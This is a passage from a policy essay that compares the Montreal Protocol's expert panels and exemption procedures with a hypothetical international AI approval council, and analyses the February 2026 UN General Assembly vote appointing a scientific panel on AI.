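Governments have largely followed technical advice for decades under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty first required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1988 scientists reported that ozone was declining more widely than the negotiators had assumed. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. If consensus fails, the treaty lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits, as long as it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. In practice, governments have agreed by consensus, so there are no vote counts to analyse.

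The closest parallel to an adequacy vote is the Montreal Protocol's procedure for exemptions. After the phase-out deadline, a country that still needed CFCs, such as for asthma inhalers, had to ask the other parties for permission. A technical panel checked whether the use was essential and whether a workable substitute existed. The parties then decided, and usually followed the panel's recommendation. The default also helped, because the ban applied unless the parties granted an exemption, which gave the applicant a strong reason to satisfy the panel. In the EU's votes on genetically modified crops, by contrast, a deadlock passed the decision to the European Commission, which was willing to approve them.

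National interests had also come to conflict less with the panel's advice. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. From 1991, a Multilateral Fund paid developing countries' extra costs of switching. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. A government therefore lost much less by accepting the panel's findings than a state would lose by giving up a leading AI system.

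Bargaining under the Montreal Protocol was harder when substitutes for a chemical were expensive. American strawberry and tomato growers wanted to keep using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, and the US asked for large exemptions from the 2005 phase-out. The parties couldn't agree on the exemptions at their regular meeting, so they held an extraordinary one in March 2004. The scientists and institutions were largely the same as for CFCs, which suggests that the cost of following advice matters at least as much as the design of the panels that give it.

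An AI council could copy the restrictive default, the narrow questions and the fund, but it couldn't count on a safe substitute that earns developers as much as the system it refuses. Mistakes about ozone were also easier to correct, because a few more tonnes of CFCs did only a little more damage and scientists could measure the result. If the council approved an AI system by mistake, it might not have time to reverse the decision.

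### The vote on the UN's AI panel

The UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by a recorded vote in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), a press summary marked as not an official record, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members don't appear in the count.

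The Assembly would probably have appointed the panel's experts without a vote if the United States hadn't asked for one. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. Ukraine supported the panel despite its doubts about Russia's nominee. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote.

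Alliances were a poor guide to the vote on the panel. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. But they risked almost nothing by disagreeing with Washington, since the panel can't stop anyone from training a system. If the same allies were voting on an American developer's application, they would have to consider chips, contracts and security guarantees.

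The vote was also not about a technical fact. Nobody had presented evidence that the experts were competent or incompetent, and no later event could prove the United States right or wrong about the UN's mandate. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that governments had already disagreed over how close the panel should be to them, with developing countries wanting some say in guiding it and richer countries opposing any channel for government influence. The ozone panels, by contrast, answer questions that governments ask and then have to act on.

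So the 117 votes in favour give little idea of how those governments would judge a safety case. The American objection is more informative, because the panel only writes reports and the United States, home to the leading AI developers, still considered it an overreach. The United States would have much more reason to object to a council that could forbid its companies' training runs.
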